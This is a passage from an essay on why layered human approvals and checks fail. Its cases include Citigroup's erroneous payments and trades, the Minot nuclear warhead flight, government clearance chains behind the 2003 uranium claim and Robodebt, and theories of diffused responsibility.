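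The court did not need to decide why the three approvals failed, since the case turned on whether the lenders could keep the money. Nobody measured how long each person spent on the review or compared it with what they would have done alone. But more effort of the usual kind would not have caught the error, because all three shared the same mistaken belief about the software. They could have studied the PRINCIPAL field for an hour and still approved the payment. They needed a reason to doubt that belief, and a colleague who shared it was unlikely to give them one.

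### The 711 warnings in London

In another Citigroup error, software warnings took the place of a second person. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which fined the firm £27.8 million, explains that the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The system therefore prepared to sell 58 million units of a share index, each worth more than $7,600, for a total of $444 billion.

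The trader did check the entry. One field on the screen should have shown the value of the basket, but the data feed that supplied the index price was down, so the software substituted a price of minus 1. It multiplied 58 million by minus 1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

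A second person checking the same field would have seen the same reassuring number, so this was probably a common-cause error too. Nobody tested that, because the trader could override most of the warnings alone.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The warning that should have shown the basket's total value instead showed that the system could not find it because market data was missing. The trader overrode every warning that traders could override. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the firm a further £33.9 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) concludes that traders could click through these warnings "with ease".

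The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box, which this time gave the order's total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

Two monitoring teams also failed to stop the sale, for reasons the regulators found more mundane than diffusion of responsibility. The team that normally watched the firm's own orders was short-staffed because of planned leave, and had handed its duties to another desk eight minutes before the trader placed the order. The covering desk, which usually watched clients' orders, received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. As European share prices fell, it phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why, although the answer was in its own monitoring system.

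The other team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 notices that the trading system had suspended an order. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the sale, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07, 11 minutes after placing the order, when they looked at a separate system that tracked the desk's exposure to the market. It showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing quickly, when it should have shown a positive one of about $1.1 billion. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10, after the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the firm lost $48 million.

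The controls that worked best were those that staff could not override. Automatic limits and other software controls blocked or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94 per cent. A limit on the total value of a basket could have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the firm did not add it to the London system until 11 days after the error.

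People who respond to an alert can also cause a loss if they see only part of the transaction. In 2018 a client of the same firm asked it to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both for being too large. The monitoring desk saw the rejected purchase but did not know about the matching sale, so it sensibly split the purchase in two. It sent an order for two million shares before the market closed and noticed the rejected sale only afterwards. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and when the price fell back the next morning, the firm lost $2.7 million.

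### $81 trillion instead of $280

The Revlon error was a misunderstanding, but Citigroup has also made what looks like a simple typing error despite two approvals. In April 2024, the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, Gandel and Franklin (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*.

Sanctions-screening software had blocked four payments to the customer's account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a back-up screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee should have deleted but did not. A second official, assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next business day, also missed the error.

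A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed the payment several hours later. No money left Citi. A Citi spokesperson told Fortune that a payment of that size could not have gone through and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*).

The $81 trillion error is better evidence of careless checking than the Revlon case. Nobody needed specialist knowledge of the software to see that the amount was wrong, since Citigroup was worth about $150 billion. But the screen was unfamiliar, and a long row of zeros is hard to read. If the checker saw the amount in the same awkward format, the display may also have caused both people's mistakes. The news reports don't describe the checker's screen, so it is impossible to tell how much of the failure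 was due to poor effort and how much to poor design.

That month, an employee in Citigroup's wealth-management business also nearly moved about $6 billion to a customer by pasting an account number into the amount field. The bank detected the error on the next business day and has since introduced tougher checks, according to *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss* (Gillespie, 2025).

### What a second approval stops

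These cases are a biased sample, because a checker who stops a wrong payment rarely makes the news. There is no public count of the errors that checkers caught, and banks do not have to report near misses to regulators. Gandel and Franklin give one of the few available counts of near misses, reporting that Citi had 10 of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023. In each, the bank paid the wrong amount but recovered the money, so these errors had also got past the first checks. Errors as large as Revlon's happen elsewhere too. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) describes research for a brief in the Revlon appeal that found five publicly reported mistaken transfers since 2014, each of hundreds of millions of dollars.

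Maker-checker control should be most reliable against unauthorised payments, but none of these employees was trying to steal, so the cases don't test that.

It should also stop most ordinary typing errors, although the $81 trillion credit shows that even a huge one can get through when the screen is confusing or the checker doesn't look carefully.

The control is weakest when the maker and the checker share a false belief or rely on the same misleading display. In the Revlon, London and $81 trillion cases, people found the error by looking at the previous day's transactions, the desk's market exposure or the bank's account balances, rather than at the entry itself. They could see that the result was wrong without understanding what had happened on the original screen.

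That kind of check can also happen before the money leaves. If Flexcube's warning had shown that $900 million was about to go out, a checker who expected to send $7.8 million would very likely have stopped, whatever they believed about the three fields. The London trader clicked through a correct total, so showing the amount is no guarantee, particularly after hundreds of other warnings. A fixed limit is harder to ignore, but it would be awkward for loan payments because a bank sometimes has to send lenders $900 million.

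## Can extra guards and checks make nuclear sites less safe?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials quickly sent more security forces to nuclear sites, and experts urged Congress to add still more. Sagan (2004), a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could increase the risk officials wanted to reduce, though without saying that sites should stop hiring guards. Sagan argued that people don't behave like spare parts, and that a larger guard force can backfire in three ways.

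### Infiltrators, shirking and overcompensation

An extra component can create a new way for the whole system to fail. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* retells Sagan's example of an aircraft with added engines. More engines make it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will explode and bring down the plane.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plane can fly on any one engine, and that on each flight each engine has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping and a one-in-a-million chance of exploding and bringing down the plane. With one engine, the plane crashes about 1,001 times in a million flights. With two, it crashes about three times, once because both engines stop and twice because one explodes. With four, the engines almost never all stop, but explosions cause about four crashes. The second engine makes the plane much safer,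 but the next two make it slightly more dangerous.

An infiltrator among guards is the equivalent of an exploding engine. If one recruit in 100 would help an attacker, a force of five has a 5 per cent chance of including at least one such person, and a force of 20 has an 18 per cent chance. Sagan calls a fault that makes all components fail a catastrophic common-mode error. It is related to the common-cause errors behind the Citibank payment, but an infiltrator can defeat colleagues even if they share no false belief and are doing their jobs well.

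Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, which is much the same as social loafing. In his numerical illustration, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it falls to zero with six guards.

Overcompensation means taking more risk because one feels protected. In Sagan's example, managers who believe security has improved start more dangerous projects. The new guards then have more to protect, and the site may be no safer even if every guard is loyal and alert. Writers also overcompensate when they take less care over a draft because a colleague will check it.

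### How quickly does effort fall?

Bunn (2004), a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. Bunn agreed with much of the warning and added that a site that expands its guard force in a hurry may exhaust its existing guards with overtime, rush background checks and training, or hold down pay. Interviews with guards suggested that all of this had happened at some US nuclear power plants after 2001.

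But Bunn showed that Sagan's shirking result depends on how quickly effort falls. Instead of subtracting 15 points for each new guard, one can multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95 if guards affect one another less. Bunn also considered a large site where a lone guard is only 10 per cent effective and each new colleague, up to the tenth guard, makes everyone 20 per cent better. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, calculated from these assumptions with each guard succeeding or failing independently:

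| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Start at 10%, multiply by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

Even on Sagan's assumptions, two guards are better than one. Beyond two, the models disagree completely, and Bunn knew of no public data that would show which is right. Bunn thought the multiplying model more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, so their managers evidently don't believe that effort vanishes after the first handful of guards. The 1979 shouting experiment also fits Bunn's view better, since people made only slightly less effort when they thought they had five companions than when they thought they had one.

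Having more guards can also make each one more effective. Some guards at US plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if they thought they could win.

Bunn argues that a larger guard force is more likely to contain an infiltrator but better able to survive one. If one of five guards joins three attackers, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 guards facing the same three should make little difference. A larger force can also spare enough people for a two-person rule on its most sensitive tasks, which a very small force may not be able to do. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

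Bunn proposed settling the question with mock break-ins at a site, using equipment similar to laser tag. Researchers could compare how guard forces of different sizes perform. But guards know when a test is taking place, so the exercises would probably understate shirking.

### A simulated site that keeps hiring

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's argument with a computer simulation, which supported two of the three mechanisms. An earlier conference version gives the equations and starts with a site that needs ten guards and has eight. Managers hire whenever they think security is too low, but they are slow to notice changes and to hire. If all the guards are loyal and work at full effort, security reaches the target and stays there.

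When some guards may be infiltrators, adding guards improves security at first and then reduces it. Ghaffarzadegan assumes that managers can properly supervise ten guards and that infiltration becomes much easier beyond that. In a force of 11, one guard in 1,000 is an infiltrator, but in a force of 12, one in 100 is. One infiltrator makes the attackers 11 times as strong. On these figures, 11 guards are almost exactly enough, but a twelfth nearly doubles the attackers' expected strength, so the site needs 22. The managers see security falling and hire more people, which makes the problem worse.

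Nobody measured any of these numbers. The model assumes that infiltration jumps tenfold at the twelfth guard, so it comes close to assuming that extra guards make the site less safe. Its more useful result is that this effect disappears if managers expand their capacity to supervise guards as they hire more.

Shirking on its own wasted money in the simulation but did not stop the site from reaching its target. Ghaffarzadegan assumes that guards work at 70 per cent of full effort when there are 20 per cent too many, and never fall below 55 per cent. Under these assumptions, about 17 guards do the work of ten, but 12 guards do the work of only 8.4, so a site that went from ten to 12 and stopped there would be less safe. This does not happen in the simulation because its managers keep hiring until security recovers. Shirking also makes infiltration worse, since the site needs more guards to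 do the same work.

*Redundancy and Reliability*, an economic model of people who rely on one another's effort, reaches the harsher conclusion that free-riding alone can make a system with more people less reliable. The two reviewers who each bear half the cost of an error that gets past them both, and who together find fewer errors than one would alone, are a similar case.

Overcompensation was the mechanism that Ghaffarzadegan's simulation did not support. On its own, it led managers to add guards and dangerous facilities together, while security stayed near the target. Over a longer period, the site grew so large that infiltrators could undermine it, no matter how weak the attackers were at the start.

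### Six warheads that nobody looked at

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that its crew did not know about. The Air Force was moving old cruise missiles between the bases after replacing their warheads with inert payloads. The bomber carried 12 missiles on two pylons, the racks that attach them to the wings. Staff at Minot had replaced the warheads on one pylon but not on the other.

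The mistake began with a change of plan. Major General Douglas Raaberg, who led the Air Force's investigation, explains in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* that supervisors decided to prepare a different pylon from the one originally listed, but the slides everyone used in meetings still showed the old one. The handling team therefore collected a pylon that nobody had prepared.

Live and inert missiles look the same from outside. To tell them apart, someone has to shine a torch through a small window in each missile and read the label. Several people should have done this before the bomber took off. The table combines Raaberg's findings with those of the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) and testimony in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008):

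| Required check | Who should have done it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure the schedule listed a prepared pylon | Munitions supervisors | They approved slides that listed the wrong one |
| Read the label on every missile in the shelter before doing anything else | Handling team | They removed the pylon after about 22 minutes, when the check alone should take about 45 |
| Verify the payload before attaching the trailer | Tow driver | The driver attached it without checking |
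| Confirm the pylon's status before allowing the move | Munitions controller | The controller did not consult the database, which still listed the warheads |
| Verify the payload on accepting the missiles | Aircraft crew chief | The crew chief did not check |
| Check all 12 missiles before the flight | Radar navigator | The navigator looked at one missile, on the inert pylon |
| Confirm that the navigator had checked them all, and record it | Aircraft commander | The commander did neither |

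The accounts disagree about whether the crew chief had to verify the payload. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, lists the crew chief among four groups who did. Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, found no technical order requiring the crew chief to verify a supposedly non-nuclear load. Raaberg told senators that about 25 people had failed to do something they were required to do.

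One person, a maintenance chief, objected. She told the assistant head of weapons handling that the pylon had never been through her shop. He phoned the team at the shelter, who assured him that it was on the schedule. He then checked another schedule and the notes on an office whiteboard. Both agreed with the team, but a colleague had copied the whiteboard notes from the incorrect slides. The assistant never called the maintenance chief back. Raaberg had no doubt that the maintenance chief would have stopped the move if the assistant had called. His checks had repeated the same mistake, but he gave them more weight than the word of the only person who knew what had happened to the pylon.

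### Did the crews rely on one another?

Raaberg concluded that, from the planning meetings to the work itself, "they all assumed the other was doing their job". He said the supervisors had trusted too much and verified nothing. Inside the shelter, it was unclear who was responsible for the most important check. The man in charge testified that he had told two colleagues to inspect the pylon and had heard that it was "good to go". One of them, who was new to the job, denied that anyone had given him the task, and Raaberg believed him.

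Some witnesses said tow drivers would skip their own check if the handling team had already done one. Under that practice, the second check depended entirely on the first, and there is no credible evidence that anyone told the drivers on this occasion that the first had been done.

Other explanations fit much of the evidence at least as well. The driver who towed the properly prepared pylon said he skipped the check because he was sure the missiles were inert, which they were. The navigator said crews learned to check only a sample. The controller said he had never learned to verify such pylons, and his supervisor confirmed it. When the Defense Science Board questioned other crews, some did not think "verify" meant physically looking at the payload.

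The board also found that procedures had weakened over the years. Crews had begun attaching trailers during the shelter check to save time. The Air Force had stopped requiring signatures and serial numbers when bomber weapons passed from one team to the next. At Minot, a single sheet of paper had replaced the orange cones and multiple placards that once marked inert missiles. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management's *Phase I Report* blamed a wider loss of focus, expertise and discipline in the Air Force's nuclear work.

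The inquiries support part of Sagan's argument. A long series of checks gave very little protection because the people making them trusted one another, shared a false belief and had learned the same shortcuts. Swain and Guttmann's rule of giving no credit to a third or later checker looks sensible here.

The inquiries don't show that fewer checks would have been safer. That would require evidence that, for example, the handling team would have read the labels if no navigator had been due to check them later, and nobody tested this. There is even less evidence of overcompensation. Keeping live and inert missiles in one shelter was safe only if crews read the labels, but Spencer and colleagues attribute the practice to a lack of storage space, not to confidence in the checks.

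The way the error was found supports having another check. The bomber stood unguarded at Barksdale for nine hours before a handling crew came to collect the missiles. The crew followed their checklist, looked through the windows and found the warheads, even though they had as much reason as anyone to expect inert missiles and more people had supposedly checked before them. The checks at Minot failed because nobody carried them out on that pylon, and one person reading one label there would probably have caught the error.

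### The record before the flight

Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate hearing, said that no breach of nuclear procedures of this magnitude had happened before. The Defense Science Board credited the people who handled the weapons with decades of competent work. During the Cold War, US forces looked after more than 9,000 deployed warheads. If adding people usually made nuclear weapons less safe, one would expect more incidents like this one.

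That record isn't due to two-person rules alone, since locks, guards and staff screening also protect the weapons. The rules work only if somebody knows a weapon is there. Everyone at Minot believed the missiles were inert, so nobody gave the warheads the extra security that a nuclear-armed bomber receives.

A unit can also keep a clean record while skipping many checks. As long as every pylon is the right one, a crew gets the same result whether or not it reads the labels. Inspections should reveal the difference, but the wing at Minot had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996 and failed one. Air Force units could know an inspection date as much as 18 months ahead, and many chose their best people for it. In June 2007, evaluators tested a two-person handling crew at Minot without notice, and the crew failed on shelter access and missile checks. The sergeant on that crew did the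 same job on the day the team collected the warheads.

Requiring another person's consent may also have prevented disasters in some cases. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), three officers voted on whether to fire its nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov vetoed the launch. Like Minot, this is a single case and doesn't show how often such checks succeed or fail. But Arkhipov knew that the weapon was nuclear and that his answer would decide whether it was fired, whereas the people who skipped their checks at Minot thought the missiles were harmless, and many could assume that someone else had looked.

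## Who is responsible when many offices have cleared a government document?

Anyone who read the labels on the missiles at Minot could tell that the warheads were live. A doubtful sentence in a government paper is harder to spot because the reader has to know the subject. Governments therefore send important papers to the offices that know the subject, and each one approves, or "clears", the text before a senior official signs it. If the sentence is wrong, each office can blame the others.

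### How a paper gets its clearances

The U.S. State Department's *Action and Clearance Procedures* (2023) describes one such system in detail. An "action office" takes charge of a paper, prepares the text and chooses the clearing offices, which should be only those with a "substantial interest" in the proposed action. It must also consult offices that have useful information but no vital stake, though it need not ask them for clearance.

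Each clearing office normally receives the whole document, and one person there answers for the office. An "ok" beside that person's name on an attached page counts as a clearance, while "info" does not. If the matter is urgent and the clearing officer already understands it well, the officer can clear the substance by phone without seeing the text. This is marked "ok-(subs)" so that later readers can distinguish it from a clearance of the text itself.

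An office that objects must promptly explain why. If the offices can't agree, the action office must send the paper and the dissent to someone senior to both. This protects objectors better than many four-eyes rules do. An office that stays silent has much less influence, because the action office must overcome delays and, if necessary, send the paper up for decision without that office's answer. In an emergency the action office can skip clearance, but its bureau then takes responsibility for doing so.

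An "ok" means that an office agrees with the proposed action, but the procedure doesn't require the clearing officer to list the facts they checked. For most correspondence, the originating office remains formally responsible for the accuracy of the whole document. But it asks for clearances partly because other offices know things that it doesn't.

Suppose a paper on a trade deal also contains a paragraph about smuggling. The economic bureau reads the passage on tariffs, the lawyers read the passages on treaties, and the regional bureau checks that nothing will offend the other government. Each may assume that the smuggling paragraph came from somebody who knows about smuggling. The drafter, who perhaps copied it from an old briefing, may take the three clearances as confirmation that it is correct.

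Having each reviewer check only their own specialty is efficient when every error falls within one of those specialties, as when an accountant and a lawyer check different parts of a contract. But an error in a paragraph that no reviewer regards as theirs could go unnoticed through any number of clearances. The State Department warns that too many clearances can be as bad as no coordination.

### Blaming the top, blaming everyone

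The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he wrote that so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought the two usual solutions distorted the idea of responsibility.

One solution is to blame whoever is in charge. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of unsigned student notes on the article, gives the main objections. Real authority rarely follows the official chain of command, and leaders don't fully control their subordinates. A leader who "accepts full responsibility" may also do so to end the inquiry. Thompson returned to that point in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), calling such acceptance a familiar ritual in which the leader suffers few consequences and the search for others responsible often stops.

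The other solution is to blame the organisation. Then its members are either all equally guilty or all excused, and the official who protested is treated the same as the one who hid the evidence. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts fining or condemning an organisation but objects to stopping there. Individual members will bear much of the burden anyway, and individual officials will have to carry out any reforms.

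### Tests and excuses

Thompson prefers to judge each official by two tests. The first is whether the official's action or failure to act was a cause of the outcome, even if not the main one. If it wasn't, the official is not to blame. The second is whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion, which can clear them completely or reduce their share of the blame.

Officials are replaceable, so one can often truthfully say, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson replies that if this excuses one official, it also excuses the replacement, and so on until nobody is responsible. The causal test therefore shouldn't require that an act was strictly necessary. If either of two deputies can release a false statement and both sign it, each signature counts as a cause because it would have been necessary if the other deputy had not signed. The excuse is even weaker under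 a four-eyes rule, where either person could have stopped the action by refusing.

According to the student notes, "It wasn't my job" is a valid excuse when the official's post really was remote from the decision. Advisers can still be responsible for a decision somebody else made, depending on how much influence they had.

Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Officials who didn't foresee the exact mistake are still responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. An official who knows that colleagues sign papers without reading them fully can't easily plead that they trusted the signatures.

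"I had no choice" usually means that all the choices were bad. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is not to blame for the storm but is still responsible for the choice. An official with one hour to clear a long paper also has a choice, and could at least write that they had read only their own section.

Thompson also advises investigators to describe the outcome narrowly. They may be able to say who left out the usual safety precautions at a well even if they cannot say who caused the oil spill.

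Even so, Thompson concedes that a large failure can do more harm than all the individuals involved deserve blame for, even taken together. The remedy is to make people responsible for the procedures themselves. After a failure, investigators should separate individual mistakes from structural faults. The organisation should then appoint named overseers to watch for these structural faults and correct them or recommend changes. Overseers who neglect this duty are to blame for the next failure, however many other people contributed to it.

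Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for refusing to name individuals. The commission blamed a "failure of imagination" and reported that information "was not shared". Nobody can tell which job to redesign without knowing who failed to share the information.

Thompson's solution to the problem of many hands adds more hands. Thompson admits the irony but replies that the new overseers would have precisely defined duties. The Berlin experiments on simulated plants give this reply some support, since people who expected feedback on their own work kept checking, but those people were checkers, not overseers. Thompson leaves a harder problem unresolved. Overseers must be both independent and well informed, but people learn most about an organisation from friends inside it.

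### Can an outcome be nobody's responsibility?

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees at first doubted that responsibility could go missing, and in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) they called such conclusions "too quick". They later asked whether any way of making decisions could guarantee that responsibility never goes missing.

Braham and van Hees's later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation*, holds a person responsible for a feature of an outcome on three conditions. The person must be able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong, their conduct must have contributed to that feature, and they must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute. If nobody meets all three, there is a responsibility void. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether they will meet at the station or the café. Each picks one at random, and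 they miss each other. Neither had an option that made missing each other less likely, so neither is responsible.

Philip Pettit, another philosopher, found a possible void in committees. Suppose three offices must decide whether to issue a statement, which should go out only if it is true, lawful and affordable. They vote on each question separately:

| | True? | Lawful? | Affordable? | Wants to issue it? |
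|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Office B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Office C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The statement goes out |

All three offices oppose the statement, but the procedure still issues it. Pettit argues that none of them is responsible, since each voted honestly. Braham and van Hees reply that any of them could have blocked it by voting "no" on a second question. The offices escape responsibility only if it would have been wrong for them to vote insincerely. The State Department's procedure avoids this problem because it doesn't count votes, and one unresolved dissent sends the paper to a more senior official.

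A responsibility void can also arise when everyone has a false but justified belief. In a clearance chain, each office might have good reason to believe, wrongly, that another had verified a claim. Braham and van Hees once argued that such voids are too peculiar to worry about in committees, but they concede that this argument is unconvincing in other settings. Thompson's rule about negligent ignorance removes some of these voids, because the belief is hard to justify in an organisation where unverified claims often get through.

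Their main result is a theorem about decisions with at least three possible outcomes. No procedure can guarantee all of the following:

- No single person can force any outcome they like.
- Somebody is always responsible for every feature of the outcome.
- Everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for exactly the same features.

To rule out voids (outcomes for which no one is responsible) without giving one person all the power, a group must accept that its members will sometimes be responsible for different things. Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation and prefer it to voids, which would let culpable managers escape responsibility. But fragmentation makes blame harder to compare, and people who had equal influence beforehand can end up with unequal shares of the blame.

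The theorem shows that a void or fragmentation can occur under any such procedure, but not how often. It assumes that every feature of an outcome is relevant, even a job candidate's baldness, although Braham and van Hees answer that the proof doesn't need all of them. It also covers only individuals, so someone who thinks a department can be a moral agent could hold the department responsible when no individual is.

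Giving a minister the power to overrule every office does not necessarily solve the problem, even though the theorem allows for one all-powerful decision-maker. The model assumes that people have the relevant knowledge, and ministers rely on clearance because they don't.

### Uranium in the State of the Union

In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, President George W. Bush cited a British government claim that Iraq had "recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa". The evidence for the claim included documents about a supposed sale by Niger. On 7 March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that the documents were forged, and the CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

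Reviewers had seen versions of the claim several times before the speech. This table follows it through the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004):

| Document | What reviewers did | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Two draft statements for Bush, September 2002 | The CIA cleared both | Bush never used them |
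| Joint intelligence estimate, 1 October | The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented | It stayed in |
| Bush's speech in Cincinnati, 7 October | The CIA objected | The White House removed it |
| State Department fact sheet, 19 December | The CIA cleared it, and the intelligence bureau objected too late | The department published it |
| State of the Union, 28 January 2003 | The CIA did not ask for its removal | Bush delivered it |
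| Colin Powell's speech to the UN, 5 February | Officials discussed it with a CIA analyst | They left it out |

The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, expressed the clearest doubts, calling the claim "highly dubious" in the October estimate. Staff formatting the estimate accidentally moved that sentence into a section on aluminium tubes, about 60 pages from the passage on uranium. INR's analysts edited their text again without noticing the move.

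The fact sheet shows how a review chain can fail to act on an objection even when a reviewer raises it promptly. At 11:28 one morning, the State Department's nonproliferation bureau emailed the draft to INR without giving a deadline. At 1:12 that afternoon, an INR analyst asked for the word "reported" before Iraq's "efforts" to obtain uranium, and wrote that his office would not sign off without it. The nonproliferation bureau had already forwarded the draft for publication without waiting for INR's answer, and it did not try to get the draft back.

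Clearance worked much better for the Cincinnati speech. A senior CIA official called together specialists on each topic in the draft, and one of them raised doubts about the Niger claim. The official sent the White House a memo asking it to remove the claim. When the next draft still contained a version of it, he alerted George Tenet, the CIA's director, who phoned Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser. The White House then took it out. The same CIA official later coordinated the review of Powell's speech, which also omitted the Niger claim. Other claims in that speech about Iraqi weapons proved false.

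The day before the State of the Union, Tenet received a paper copy of the draft and handed it to an assistant to pass on. He never read it. Nobody in the office that should have received it could recall who, if anyone, was reviewing it. This comparison is good evidence for Thompson's view that named people should have defined duties, but it is imperfect because some CIA analysts had by then come to regard the claim as more useful to their case.

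Alan Foley, who ran the CIA's arms-control centre, discussed the sentence by phone with Robert Joseph of the White House's National Security Council staff. Both told the Senate committee that they never discussed whether the claim was credible. Foley was worried about revealing secret sources, and they agreed that it was better to cite the published British report. Tenet (2003), in *Statement by George J. Tenet, Director of Central Intelligence*, gave a different account, in which CIA officials raised concerns about the fragmentary intelligence but eventually agreed that the text was "factually correct" because Britain had made the claim. Tenet wrote that this "should not have been the test". On either account, the CIA cleared the sentence without vouching for the claim itself.

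Foley and the CIA's Iraq nuclear analysts still believed that Iraq was probably seeking African uranium, so they might have approved the sentence even after a more careful review. INR was the office most likely to have stopped it, but the Senate committee's account of the speech mentions no INR review.

### Who took the blame

In July 2003 Bush told reporters that the speech "was cleared by the intelligence services" (Fox News, 2015). Under Thompson's tests this is a fairly strong plea of ignorance, since Tenet and Hadley both said that Bush had every reason to trust the text. Richard Gephardt, a Democrat running for president, took the hierarchical view, arguing in the Los Angeles Times' *President Stands by the CIA* that a president is ultimately responsible for what he tells the public.

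Tenet accepted responsibility within hours of Bush's remark. The next day a spokesman announced that Bush had "moved on" and considered the issue closed, according to VOA's *Bush Pleased CIA Director Has Taken Responsibility for Falsehood in January Speech* (2003). This sequence is the ritual Thompson describes. Tenet's plea of ignorance is weaker than Bush's because Tenet had personally intervened against the claim in October. The Senate committee concluded that he should have read the speech and checked it himself.

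This time the ritual didn't end the search for who was responsible. White House staff found the CIA's October memos, and on 22 July Hadley spoke at the White House's *Press Briefing on Iraq WMD and SOTU Speech* (2003). He was the senior official directly responsible for clearing the substance of presidential speeches on national security. He had received the memos and Tenet's call, but had forgotten the controversy less than four months later. "I failed in that responsibility", he told reporters. He added that "a number of people had an opportunity to avoid the problem". That was true, but under Thompson's causal test it doesn't reduce his own responsibility.

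So there was no responsibility void over the sentence. Hadley could have struck it out, Foley could have questioned its credibility, and Tenet could have read the draft. Their responsibility was fragmented, because each had failed at a different task. Each person's share of responsibility for the decision to go to war is much less clear, because that decision rested on far more than this sentence.

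### Robodebt and the paper that left out the problem

Australia's Robodebt scheme recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits by averaging people's annual income. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then earned nothing and received benefits for the other half. The scheme spread their $26,000 over 26 fortnights, so they seemed to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If they could not prove otherwise, the government demanded money. The Australian Government's *Government Response* records that a Royal Commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

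The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) documents the approvals. Officials at the Department of Human Services developed the idea and sent it to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, on 12 February 2015. Eight days later he authorised them to develop it further with his department, Social Services. On 25 March the Cabinet committee that reviews spending approved it as one of 51 budget proposals from the Social Services portfolio.

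Lawyers at Social Services had already advised against averaging. A former director there called the advice "black and white", according to SBS News. But the paper that reached the Cabinet committee mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle, so even ministers who read the whole paper would not have found the problem. Every later approver relied on the same incomplete paper, which resembles a common-cause error, except that here an official had misled colleagues on purpose.

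The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officers at Social Services while they prepared the submission. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Ombudsman then concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, so deception had also undermined an independent review. The commission found no corrupt conduct by Morrison or three other officials. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

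Several of Thompson's excuses appear in the evidence. In 2014, one director shared a colleague's worry that nobody had tested the proposal with policy or legal experts, but felt time pressure to push it forward (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). The top official at the department that ran the scheme testified that she didn't "turn her mind" to its legality when it was first proposed (Carisbrooke, SBS News).

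The Royal Commission accepted that Morrison's department should have warned him of the legal problems. According to The New Daily (2023), it still found that he had failed in his duty to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed and the scheme was lawful. Morrison rejected the findings against him. He was later cleared of corruption, which is consistent with the Commission's finding because a minister can neglect a duty without acting corruptly.

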